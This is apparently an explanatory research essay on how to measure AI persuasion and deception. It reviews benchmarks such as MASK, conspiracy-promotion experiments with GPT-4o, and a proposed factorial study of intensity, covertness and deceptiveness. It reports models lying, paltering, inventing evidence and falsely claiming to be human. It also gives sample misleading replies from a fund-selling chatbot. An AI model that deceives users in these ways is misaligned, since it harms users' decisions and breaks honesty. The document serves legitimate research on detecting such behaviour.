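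Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot that says a fund "has grown in each of the last five years" is paltering if it chose those years to hide earlier losses. An omission is more passive, such as a summary of the fund that doesn't mention performance. In research on negotiation, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) found that people who paltered tended to focus on the truth of their statements, while their counterparts focused on having been misled.

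A speaker can also lie about itself, as the AI accounts on Reddit did when they invented professions for themselves. Games make such lies easy to score because the rules determine the truth. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a model secretly leads one side, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. It will probably lose if it tells the truth, so lying gives it a better chance of winning. *AI Deception* (2023) describes GPT-4 playing a killer in another game and insisting that it had been in the bathroom the whole time. But these games reward lying, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would lie to a customer.

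The secret-keeping games that Gausen describes don't measure lying well either, because an AI system could win them without lying. AISI warns that people may share sensitive information more freely when they don't know they are talking to an AI. A false claim to be human can therefore do harm without changing anyone's opinion.

### What listeners take for granted

Steven McCornack's information manipulation theory (1992) explains how a speaker can mislead with or without false statements. It builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that listeners expect a speaker to give enough information (quantity), to have good grounds for believing it (quality), to stay on the subject (relevance) and to be clear (manner). Listeners use these expectations to fill in what the speaker leaves out. Someone who asks how a fund has done and hears only about good years will assume there were no bad ones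 worth mentioning. According to McCornack, a message deceives when the speaker covertly violates one or more of these expectations.

Suppose a user asks the savings chatbot four questions. The fund's two losing years were six and eight years ago, it charges 0.9% a year, and the app earns a commission.

| What the user asks about | The chatbot's reply | Expectation violated | What the user may wrongly conclude |
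|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the fund has ever lost money | "It has never had a losing year." | Quality | There were no losses |
| How it did over the last ten years | "It has grown in each of the last five years." | Quantity | The earlier years were just as good |
| Whether the app earns a commission | "We only list funds from authorised managers." | Relevance | The app has nothing to gain |
| The annual fee | "The ongoing charge accrues daily against net assets and is reflected in the unit price." | Manner | The fee is too small to matter |

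Only the first reply is false. If the chatbot had answered the third question with "I can't discuss commissions", it would have withheld the same fact, but the user would have known that something was missing. If the user had never asked, not mentioning the commission would count mainly as covertness. Dodging a direct question in a way that suggests the answer is "no" is also deceptive.

The four categories overlap. The reply about authorised managers is both irrelevant and incomplete, so two careful raters might classify it differently. For a test, it matters more that they agree it is misleading. Raters need a standard for judging quantity, because no seller can mention every fact about a fund. Testers can list in advance the facts a reasonable buyer would want, such as fees, losses and commissions, and check which the chatbot left out.

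### Three measures of deceptiveness

One way to measure deceptiveness is to check a chatbot's claims against the facts, as Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) did. This requires no theory of what the chatbot believes, but it can't distinguish a lie from an error. The last three replies about the Harbour Fund would also pass this check, because each is true on its own.

**Comparing claims with the model's own beliefs.** Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test for lies with 1,500 examples. Each example works like this:

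1. The researchers give the model a reason to state something false, for instance by asking it to write material for someone whose interests conflict with the truth.
2. They ask the model about the same fact three times in a neutral way, and add two indirect questions if the answer is a simple yes or no.
3. If its answers are consistent, they count them as its belief. If not, they record that it has no belief.
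4. They count a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts the belief.

Another model sorts the replies, and its final verdicts agreed with the researchers' own labels in 86.4% of 150 examples.

Among ten models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. These rates are out of date because newer models have replaced those tested. The difference between accuracy and honesty is a more lasting finding. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60), so better results on a fact-check don't show that a model lies less.

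*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure, one of which closely resembles the Harbour Fund case. Private instructions give the model specific facts but encourage it to tell the user a false story. The researchers don't need to ask what the model believes, because the instructions include the facts.

MASK has two gaps that matter for persuasion. Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded omissions, so a true statement that misleads by leaving something out, such as "It has grown in each of the last five years", would not count as a lie. Their honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasion doesn't lower it. A hypothetical model that lies in 20% of cases, evades in 70% and tells the truth in 10% would score 80%, while one that lies in 30% and tells the truth in 70% would score 70%.

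*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares beliefs and statements across many claims at once. For each claim, the researchers record the probability *p* that the model assigns to its being true, and whether the model then calls it true or false. They calculate a correlation from these:

r = (mean p of claims called true − mean p of claims called false) / standard deviation of p × √(q(1 − q))

*q* is the share of claims that the model calls true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model calls half of all claims true, and the average *p* is 0.8 for those and 0.2 for the rest. If the standard deviation of *p* is 0.35, r is (0.6 / 0.35) × 0.5, or about 0.86. A result near 1 means the model's statements match its beliefs, and a result near −1 means they systematically contradict them. A result near zero means the two are at most weakly related, which is the indifference to truth that the title refers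 to.

Researchers can test for false beliefs by asking listeners factual questions after the conversation and comparing their answers with those of a control group. If 60% of the chatbot's users believe the fund has never lost money, compared with 15% of people who read a fact sheet, the chatbot has created a false belief in about 45% of its users (these figures are invented too). This method can detect the effects of all four replies, but it doesn't show whether a lie or an honest mistake caused the false belief. A lie that nobody believes would also score zero, so testers still need the transcript to score attempts to deceive.

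| | Checking facts | Comparing with beliefs | Testing listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Detects it, but may mistake it for a lie | Correctly finds no lie | Detects it if people believe it |
| Lie | Detects it if the claim is false | Detects it | Detects it if people believe it |
| Misleading truth | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if people draw the false conclusion |
| Omission | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if people fill the gap wrongly |
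| False statement about itself | Detects it only if the checker knows the set-up | Detects it if the model knows the truth | Detects it if researchers ask about the speaker |

### Can something without beliefs deceive?

One objection is that a language model can't deceive anyone because it only predicts text and has no beliefs. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Under that definition, a model without beliefs couldn't deceive anyone.

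Ren and colleagues respond by defining a belief as an answer that stays consistent when nobody is pushing the model to lie. Other researchers borrow from biology to define deception without referring to beliefs. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, bases its definition on research into animal signals. A hoverfly, for example, has a wasp's stripes but no sting. Birds avoid it because stripes usually mean a sting, and the fly benefits. Biologists can call this deceptive without deciding what the fly believes.

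*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adapts this idea to language models. It defines a model's output as deceptive if the output meets two conditions. The output must communicate the opposite of a truth available to the model in its training data or the conversation. It must also help the model carry out its instructions if a trusting, rational recipient acts on it. "It has never had a losing year" meets both conditions if the chatbot has the fund's record and instructions to sell.

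A functional definition can count a mistake as deception. A model can't reliably recall everything in its training data. If it fails to recall the fund's losses while trying to sell the fund, its false claim meets both conditions, even if it would have made the same mistake when it wasn't selling anything.

Testers can better distinguish ordinary errors from false claims that serve a sales goal by changing what the model has to sell. In an invented example, a model selling the Harbour Fund wrongly denies that fund's losses in 30% of conversations, but does so in only 10% when selling a rival. The 10% looks like ordinary error, while the extra 20 percentage points depend on the sales goal. Testers can make this comparison without access to the model's beliefs.

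The functional definition also doesn't assign blame. A hoverfly isn't responsible for its stripes, and calling a chatbot deceptive in this sense doesn't settle whether the developer, the app or the fund's manager is at fault. This is acceptable for measurement, since a user who buys the fund because of an invented record has been misled, whatever happened inside the model.

### Right and wrong answers in a paid quiz

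*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* includes an experiment that measures what people end up believing. 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and rewards for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for steering them successfully. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Participants knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

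| | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised that by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong answer. Deception moved accuracy by more points, but truthful persuasion achieved a larger share of its possible effect. Truthful persuasion could only improve the 29.8% of answers that people would otherwise get wrong, and it achieved 12.2 / 29.8, or 41%, of that possible improvement. Deceptive persuasion could spoil the 70.2% that people would otherwise get right, and it caused 15.1 / 70.2, or 22%, of that possible damage. For the human persuaders, the figures are 26% and 11%.

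A follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 had similar results. People working alone answered 75.3% of questions correctly, compared with 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. By the same calculation, the model produced 34% of the possible increase in accuracy and 23% of the possible decrease.

Deceptive persuasion also lost its effect faster. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the share of people who followed its advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further question. It didn't fall significantly when Claude argued for right answers. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer after Claude argued against it followed its later advice less often (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). The researchers think these people learned that Claude was unreliable. The pattern didn't appear with human persuaders,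 as it should have if the explanation were that knowledgeable people are both more confident and harder to persuade.

The quiz can't show how much persuasive power comes from lying, because the side the persuader argued for changed along with its honesty. A fairer comparison would have a persuader argue for the same conclusion with and without permission to lie.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

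*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for such a comparison, from three experiments with 2,724 American participants in total. Thomas Costello also led the *Just the Facts* study.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The results included only participants with ratings between 25 and 75. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

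The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had trained further to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. In the third, the standard version had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI fact-checker rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against | Average accuracy, for | Average accuracy, against |
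|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, lying allowed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard, lying allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

When the model could lie, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. OpenAI's safeguards made no significant difference. Instructing the model to be accurate more than halved the effect of promoting a theory, while debunking remained about as effective as before.

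In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common after debunking than after promotion, a difference the averages don't show. Belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of people in the debunking group, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments for the theory. Promotion more often produced small increases in belief.

People gave the conspiracy-promoting AI better ratings. In the first experiment, they scored its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI, and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more. This may be partly because the AI supported an idea they already found plausible. Still, these results suggest that asking people whether an AI's arguments seem good is a poor way to detect deception.

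### Calculating the deception premium

The extra persuasion that a speaker gains by misleading people can be called a "deception premium", although, like "concealment premium", this is not an established term. It is another subtraction:

deception premium = effect with deception allowed − effect when the persuader must use accurate, non-misleading claims

The second and third experiments come closest to this comparison because they used the same model. The effect of promoting a theory was 11.9 points without the accuracy instruction and 4.8 points with it, a drop of 7.1 points, or about 60%.

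The published confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 0.8 and 1.0 points. The premium therefore has a standard error of √(0.8² + 1.0²), or about 1.3 points, and a 95% interval of roughly 4.5 to 9.6 points. Neither experiment used a neutral conversation as a control, but any general drift in people's answers should largely cancel in the subtraction.

One weakness is that the two groups came from separate experiments, so participants weren't randomly assigned between them. The debunking results provide a partial check. Debunking was 1.7 points weaker in the third experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it reflected a general difference between the two groups of participants, the premium would be 5.4 points (7.1 − 1.7), with a wider interval of about 1.4 to 9.4.

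The result differs from that of Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found no persuasive gain from telling a model to fabricate information. Their instruction barely changed the model's accuracy, whereas here average accuracy rose from 77 to 90. The subject probably matters too, because plenty of true facts support each side of a debate about rail investment, but far fewer support the claim that the moon landings were faked.

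### What else the accuracy instruction changed

The instruction made the model less likely to promote the theory. Judging by its first reply, the model did so in 85.4% of the conversations where it was supposed to. The researchers reviewed 60 of the other conversations and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it presented accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points across the conversations in which the model failed to promote it.

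These failures account for much of the 7.1 points. The overall effect is a weighted average, so it is possible to work out the effect in the conversations where the model complied:

4.8 = 0.854 × effect when it complied + 0.146 × (−14.4)

This gives about 8.1 points, so the premium is 11.9 − 8.1 = 3.8 points, about a third of the effect. The other 3.3 points come from conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory.

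Costello and colleagues report a "67% relative efficacy reduction" in the compliant conversations compared with the second experiment, but their other figures suggest that 67% is the share of the effect that remained. That would leave an effect of about 8 points rather than 4. In a comparison of compliant conversations, promotion was 3.2 points weaker than debunking. Debunking had an effect of 11.2 points, so promotion had an effect of about 8. They also report a 58% reduction compared with the first experiment, where the effect was larger. If 67% were the reduction from the second experiment, the reduction from the first should be more than 67%.

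The 7.1-point premium is the better estimate of what a developer would achieve with an accuracy instruction, because refusals are part of the benefit. The 3.8-point premium is closer to what false claims add when a persuader keeps trying. It is still uncertain, because the model may have refused to promote the theories with the least evidence. Leaving those out of the third experiment but not the second would make the groups less comparable.

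The instruction may also have changed intensity. A model that can't invent evidence may make fewer claims or add more hedges, which could weaken its case. The steady debunking results don't rule this out, because someone arguing against a conspiracy theory has many true facts to use. A ban on false claims might reduce the number of claims only in arguments for the theory.

The debate experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how large such an effect could be. Cutting an AI's claims by two-thirds and slowing its replies reduced persuasion by 4.2 points, slightly more than the 3.8-point premium. Small changes in the number of claims seem to matter less. After coaching, human debaters made 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, but weren't significantly more persuasive. If conspiracy beliefs respond to information in the same way as political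 views, only a very large drop in the number of claims could explain most of the 3.8 points.

### Misleading people with accurate claims

Even when it had to be accurate, the model raised belief by about 8 points in the conversations where it did promote the theory. Costello and colleagues think it did this partly by paltering, which could involve emphasising suspicious facts, leaving out context, or placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false. For example, the US Navy sprayed bacteria over San Francisco in a secret test in 1950. A chatbot could mention this in a conversation about aircraft trails and let the user conclude that the government is spraying people now.

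In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory still raised belief by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. This comparison is only suggestive, because theories with more true facts in their favour would produce more accurate conversations and might also be easier to believe.

The premium calculated from these experiments therefore covers false claims but not all deception. A persuader that also had to avoid misleading implications would probably have less effect, so the full premium would be larger. But not all of the remaining 8 points come from deception. Some conspiracy theories are true or partly true, and good evidence for one gives an unsure person a reason to become more confident.

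*Machine Bullshit* provides a useful starting set of categories, including paltering, weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement), empty rhetoric and unverified claims. Weasel words resemble McCornack's violations of manner, and unverified claims resemble his violations of quality. Judging paltering requires looking at the whole conversation. A rater could flag the reply about five years of growth as paltering only if they knew about the earlier losses.

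### Correcting the false beliefs

Everyone who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory later learned that the AI might have misled them. They then talked to another AI, which had the transcript of the first conversation and instructions to correct each false claim. This lowered belief by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second. Both times, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

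This is encouraging evidence that the new beliefs weren't fixed, but the conditions were unusually good for a correction. The correction came immediately, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and followed a notice from the researchers that some of those claims were false. People may also have lowered their ratings because they could tell what the researchers wanted. Someone misled by a chatbot at home might never find out, and a correction weeks later could be less effective.

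## A test design that varies the three properties separately

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr came close to isolating covertness, and the conspiracy experiments came close to isolating deceptiveness. But the studies used different chatbots, topics and participants, so their results can't show which property adds more to persuasion. A factorial experiment could show this by giving each property a low and a high version and testing every combination. Three properties make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions, and a ninth group talks to a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade anyone. The design below is a proposal assembled from published methods, and the results in its worked examples are invented.

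### Choosing the subject and writing the conditions

The topic should have plenty of true facts on each side, so that an honest chatbot doesn't run out of arguments. Participants should have no firm view on it, and a lie about it should do them no lasting harm. An invented product meets these conditions well. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds and supplements in their study, and the non-profit organisations that participants could donate to. They stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look those organisations up.

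In the proposed experiment, participants divide a hypothetical £1,000 between the Harbour Fund and a rival, talk to a chatbot that promotes the Harbour Fund, and divide the money again. The researchers invented both funds, so they know whether each claim about them is true.

A full study would use several products or policies, because persuasion varies so much between topics. In an expanded version of their conspiracy study, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues estimated how much people's belief in a theory differed depending on whether an AI argued for or against it. The difference ranged from 18 points for a cover-up at Area 51 to 39 points for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job. In the full study, the analysis would give each product or policy its own starting level, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with their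 60 policies.

The eight conditions need only four prompts, because covertness changes on the participant's screen.

| Property | Low version | High version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | The chatbot makes each point once and drops the subject after a refusal | It urges a decision in every reply, stresses the time limit and returns to the fund after each refusal | Twelve claims per conversation, and their accuracy |
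| Covertness | A card says that the chatbot is an AI, that its operator earns a commission on the Harbour Fund, and that it will try to get the user to choose that fund | A card of the same length says that the chatbot is an AI and explains how to use the chat | The model and its prompt |
| Deceptiveness | The chatbot works from an accurate fact sheet that includes the fund's fees and losses | It works from a doctored sheet in which four of the twelve claims are false or misleading | Number of claims, wording and pressure |

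As in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot is never told which card a participant saw. The card in the covert version leaves out the commission but doesn't call the advice impartial, because that claim would make it deceptive. If a participant asks whether the chatbot has a motive, it replies in all eight conditions that it can't discuss its operator's business, which withholds the answer without giving a false one.

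A simpler way to make a chatbot deceptive is to permit it to lie, but models use that permission very differently. When Costello and colleagues let four companies' models invent evidence for conspiracy theories, the share of false claims was 4% for GPT-5.2, 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. A comparison of those models would mix how much they lied with how well their lies worked. (Claude had the largest effect, raising belief by 23 points, although Grok and Gemini made false claims about twice as often.)

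A doctored fact sheet gives every model the same falsehoods. The model has no indication that they are false, so it has no reason to refuse, and the operator designs the deception. But the experiment can't measure how well a model invents its own lies.

In this design, intensity means pressure. The number of claims stays fixed because it has a large effect of its own and because a chatbot that makes more claims has more chances to mislead. Every participant must have a real time limit, such as ten minutes to make the choice. Otherwise the high-intensity chatbot would also be lying about the deadline.

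After participants make their first allocation, software randomly assigns them to one of the nine groups. The control group has a balanced conversation about the two funds. The main analysis includes every conversation, even those in which the model did not follow its instructions, and the allocations of people who quit early, if the researchers can obtain them. The people who most dislike pressure may quit because of it, and leaving them out would make pressure look more effective than it is.

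### Checking that only one property changed

Each change needs a manipulation check to confirm that the other two properties did not change. The check for pressure counts commands and reminders in the transcripts. This follows *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, which argues for defining message variables by features of the message instead of by their effects on the audience.

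With invented numbers, the results of the check might look like this:

| Change from low to high | Replies with pressure | Claims per conversation | False or misleading claims | People who could name the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 5% → 60% | 12.1 → 12.0 | 16% → 17% | 48% → 56% |
| Covertness | 32% → 33% | 12.0 → 12.1 | 17% → 16% | 80% → 24% |
| Deceptiveness | 32% → 33% | 12.2 → 11.9 | 1% → 32% | 53% → 51% |

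Each change had a large effect on its own measure. The only sizeable side effect is in the first row, where pressure helped some people work out the chatbot's goal. An equivalence test, like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran on the AI label, should rule out side effects above a limit set in advance, such as one claim per conversation.

Costello and colleagues' experiments with standard GPT-4o show how such a check works on real data. When the model argued for a conspiracy theory, the instruction to be accurate cut the share of false claims from 23% to 6%. The average number of checkable claims hardly changed (12.6 and 12.0 per conversation), and the AI wrote about 1,250 words in each experiment. This makes it less likely that the accurate version persuaded less simply because it said less. However, the averages include conversations in which the model argued against the theories, so they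 could hide a modest fall in those where it argued for them. A comparison with the version without safeguards would fail the check on length, because that version wrote only about 820 words.

An accuracy instruction can also change how certain a model sounds. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that demanding accuracy pushes a model to make narrower claims but state them more firmly, since hedges sound like uncertainty. A check on intensity should therefore measure expressed certainty as well as length and pressure.

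### Outcomes and debriefing

Participants make their second allocation right after the conversation, before any question that might put them on guard. They then make a choice with real money, such as whether to invest a small bonus. A quiz about the fund's fees and losses measures false beliefs. Finally, participants answer questions about the chatbot's aim and how much pressure they felt.

Before leaving, everyone learns that the funds were invented and sees the accurate and doctored fact sheets side by side. They receive the full bonus whatever they chose, and retake the quiz to check that the correction worked. In the conspiracy experiments, participants had to confirm they understood that they had probably read false claims before the correction began. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz.

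### The regression in words

A regression is an equation that estimates how much each part of a design contributed to the outcome. To keep the equation readable, this version leaves out the separate starting level for each subject:

y = α + γx + P × (τ + βI·I + βC·C + βD·D + βIC·I·C + βID·I·D + βCD·C·D + βICD·I·C·D) + error

Here *y* is the percentage of the money a person puts in the Harbour Fund after the conversation, and *x* is how far their first allocation was from the average. *P* is 1 for people who talked to a persuasive chatbot and 0 for the control group. *I*, *C* and *D* stand for intensity, covertness and deceptiveness, and each is −½ for the low version and +½ for the high one.

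| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | The control group's average final allocation, for people who started at the average |
| γ | How much higher the final allocation is for each extra point in the first one |
| τ | The average effect of the eight persuasive chatbots, compared with the control group |
| βI | The extra effect of high intensity, averaged over the other conditions |
| βC | The extra effect of hiding the aim, averaged over the other conditions |
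| βD | The extra effect of false or misleading claims, averaged over the other conditions |
| βIC | How much more pressure adds when the aim is hidden than when it is disclosed |
| βID | How much more pressure adds when the claims are deceptive than when they are accurate |
| βCD | How much more hiding the aim adds when the claims are deceptive than when they are accurate |
| βICD | How much βIC differs between deceptive and accurate chatbots |

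The last four coefficients are interactions, meaning that the effect of one property depends on another. The premiums are contrasts, which compare the average of some groups with the average of others:

concealment premium = average of the four groups with a hidden aim − average of the four groups with a disclosed aim = βC

deception premium = average of the four deceptive groups − average of the four accurate groups = βD

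For an app whose chatbot is gentle and accurate, the relevant figure may be the concealment premium for that kind of chatbot alone. Among the groups given such a chatbot, this is the hidden-aim group's average minus the disclosed-aim group's, which equals βC − βIC/2 − βCD/2 + βICD/4.

Many researchers code the low version of each property as 0 and the high version as 1. In a model with interactions, the coefficient for covertness then gives its effect only for a gentle, accurate chatbot, and readers who mistake this for the average effect can be badly wrong. Leaving out the interactions can also mislead. In *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) report that 19 of 27 factorial experiments in leading economics journals left them out, and that more than half of the results lost significance once the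 analysis included them. If researchers instead code the versions as −½ and +½ and use groups of equal size, the average effects are the same with or without the interactions. But leaving the interactions out would still hide the fact that an effect was large in one condition and absent in another.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models go through the experiment. The figures, which are invented, show how much more of their money people put into the Harbour Fund than the control group did, in percentage points.

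| Intensity | Aim | Claims | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Disclosed | Accurate | 5 | 6 |
| High | Disclosed | Accurate | 6 | 4 |
| Low | Hidden | Accurate | 13 | 8 |
| High | Hidden | Accurate | 14 | 6 |
| Low | Disclosed | Deceptive | 6 | 12 |
| High | Disclosed | Deceptive | 7 | 14 |
| Low | Hidden | Deceptive | 14 | 14 |
| High | Hidden | Deceptive | 15 | 16 |
| **Average** | | | **10** | **10** |

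Both models would score ten points on a test that reported only average efficacy. Testing only the strongest combination would be hardly more informative, because the models would score 15 and 16.

For Model A, the four groups with a hidden aim average (13 + 14 + 14 + 15) / 4 = 14 points, and the four with a disclosed aim average 6. The concealment premium is therefore 8 points. The same subtraction gives the other figures:

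| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of intensity | 1 | 0 |
| Concealment premium | 8 | 2 |
| Deception premium | 1 | 8 |
| Interaction of intensity and deceptiveness | 0 | 4 |

Model A gets most of its extra influence from people not knowing its aim, while Model B gets it from false or misleading claims. Pressure has an average effect of zero for Model B because it adds 2 points when the claims are deceptive and subtracts 2 when they are accurate. Perhaps people put up with being pushed towards a fund that has supposedly never lost money, but resent it when they know about the losses.

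### How many people the experiment needs

Interactions need far more participants than average premiums because they compare smaller groups. With *N* people spread evenly over the eight persuasive conditions and a standard deviation of σ, a premium compares one half of the sample with the other. Its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

An interaction between two properties compares four quarters of the sample, which gives 4σ/√N. The interaction of all three compares eight eighths, which gives 8σ/√N. To have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance, the true effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. For a premium of δ points, this means

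N = (2.8 × 2σ / δ)²

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 19.5 points after adjusting for people's starting views, so 20 points is a reasonable guess for planning.

| What the researchers want to detect | People needed if it is 4 points | People needed if it is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| A premium | 784 | 3,136 |
| An interaction of two properties | 3,136 | 12,544 |
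| The interaction of all three | 12,544 | 50,176 |

Dividing 784 people among the eight conditions puts 98 in each, and a control group of 196 would bring the total for one model to 980. With 784 people per model, the experiment would have a better than 80% chance of detecting that Model A's concealment premium is 6 points larger than Model B's. It would have only about a 29% chance of detecting Model B's 4-point interaction.

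Interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes an interaction half the size of the main effect, which corresponds to the increase from 784 to 12,544 in the table. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. The few interaction estimates that do reach significance are, on average, more than three times too large.

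Statisticians have argued about interactions in factorial experiments for 90 years. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts how Jerzy Neyman objected in 1935 that a factorial experiment estimates one treatment's own effect poorly if treatments interact. Frank Yates replied that only a factorial experiment can reveal whether they do. Both points apply here, so a sensible plan is to choose a sample large enough to estimate the premiums, publish the interactions with their confidence intervals, and not treat a nonsignificant interaction as zero. Larger studies are possible, since Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) recruited nearly 77,000 people.

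### When fewer conditions are enough

A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations. With three properties, a half-size design has four conditions, for example three with a single property at its high level and one with all three high. This saves work on writing and checking prompts. It doesn't reduce the number of people needed to estimate a premium, because estimating each premium still means comparing one half of the sample with the other.

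The smaller design mixes each premium with the interaction between the other two properties. For Model B, the four conditions have effects of 4, 8, 12 and 16 points. The two with a hidden aim average (8 + 16) / 2 = 12, and the two with a disclosed aim average (4 + 12) / 2 = 8, so the concealment premium seems to be 4 points. The true premium is 2 points, and the other 2 come from the interaction between intensity and deceptiveness. For Model A, which has no interactions, the smaller design gives the correct premium of 8 points.

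Testing only half of the possible conditions is therefore suitable for a first screening of many models, or when a pilot study has found that the interactions are small. This approach is safer with more factors. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes a trial with five components that uses 16 of the 32 possible conditions. Each main effect in that trial is inseparable only from the interaction of the four other components, which is likely to be tiny.

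Another option is to test one gentle, open and accurate chatbot and three others that each raise a single property. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend leaving out the combined conditions when researchers mainly want the effect of each treatment on its own. For Model B, this design would correctly estimate that hiding the aim adds 2 points to the effect of the gentle, open and accurate chatbot, and that deception adds 6. It compares quarters of the sample instead of halves, so detecting a premium takes twice as many people as detecting an average premium of the same size in the full design. It can't show what happens when a chatbot combines pressure, concealment and lies.

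### Can raters tell the three properties apart?

The design depends on scoring transcripts correctly. An AI judge is cheap and consistent. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), for example, a model scored the same documents five times with agreement above 0.99, where 1 would be perfect. Even with agreement that high, the model could have been measuring the wrong thing.

Chen and colleagues tested seven AI judges on small edits to scientific claims. Three people had confirmed which edits made a claim go further than the evidence allowed. The judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits that changed only a sentence's form, but they changed it after only 31.9% of edits that altered the meaning. They did especially poorly on edits that made a claim sound more certain. They changed their verdict 21% of the time when a hedge was removed and 23.5% of the time when an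 intensifier was added, compared with 44.5% when a claim was extended to a new domain.

A judge like this could give two chatbots the same score for forcefulness even though one has dropped every "may" and "might". Before using a judge, researchers should therefore edit some transcripts by hand, adding pressure to some and only reformatting others, and check whether its scores change only when pressure was added. They should also use the same judge and prompt for every group, because both choices can affect the scores. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that switching the judging model changed leniency by up to 56 percentage points, and that a more detailed prompt could reduce leniency by 29 points.

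Agreement with people needs a correction for chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person and a judge each flag 10% of replies for pressure. If they flagged replies at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), mostly on the replies that neither flagged. If they actually agree on 88%, Cohen's kappa is

(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

which is low. The conspiracy study has a real example of how misleading raw agreement can be. AI raters agreed with a person on 87% of social media posts when deciding which side a post took, and an AI judge agreed with people on 84% of conversations when deciding whether the model had tried to persuade. The lower percentage had the higher kappa (0.66, compared with 0.62).

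An AI judge that agrees well with people may still confuse one property with another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes AI judges that mix up separate qualities of a text, such as fluency and relevance. A judge may likewise rate a message as deceptive because it is forceful. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, devised a test for this problem, which measures each property in at least two ways and compares all the correlations between the scores. This invented example uses human raters and an AI judge. The figures in brackets show how consistent each one's scores are.

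| | People: intensity | People: covertness | People: deceptiveness | Judge: intensity | Judge: covertness | Judge: deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: intensity | (0.82) | | | | | |
| People: covertness | 0.08 | (0.90) | | | | |
| People: deceptiveness | 0.20 | 0.12 | (0.78) | | | |
| Judge: intensity | **0.66** | 0.05 | 0.25 | (0.97) | | |
| Judge: covertness | 0.06 | **0.81** | 0.10 | 0.09 | (0.98) | |
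| Judge: deceptiveness | 0.31 | 0.11 | **0.49** | 0.58 | 0.14 | (0.96) |

The bold figures show how well people and the judge agree about the same property, and they should be high. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists the other rules. Each bold figure should be higher than the correlations between different properties, whether the scores come from different raters or the same one. The judge's deceptiveness scores break this rule. They correlate more strongly with its own intensity scores (0.58) than with people's deceptiveness scores (0.49), so the judge probably rates forceful replies as dishonest.

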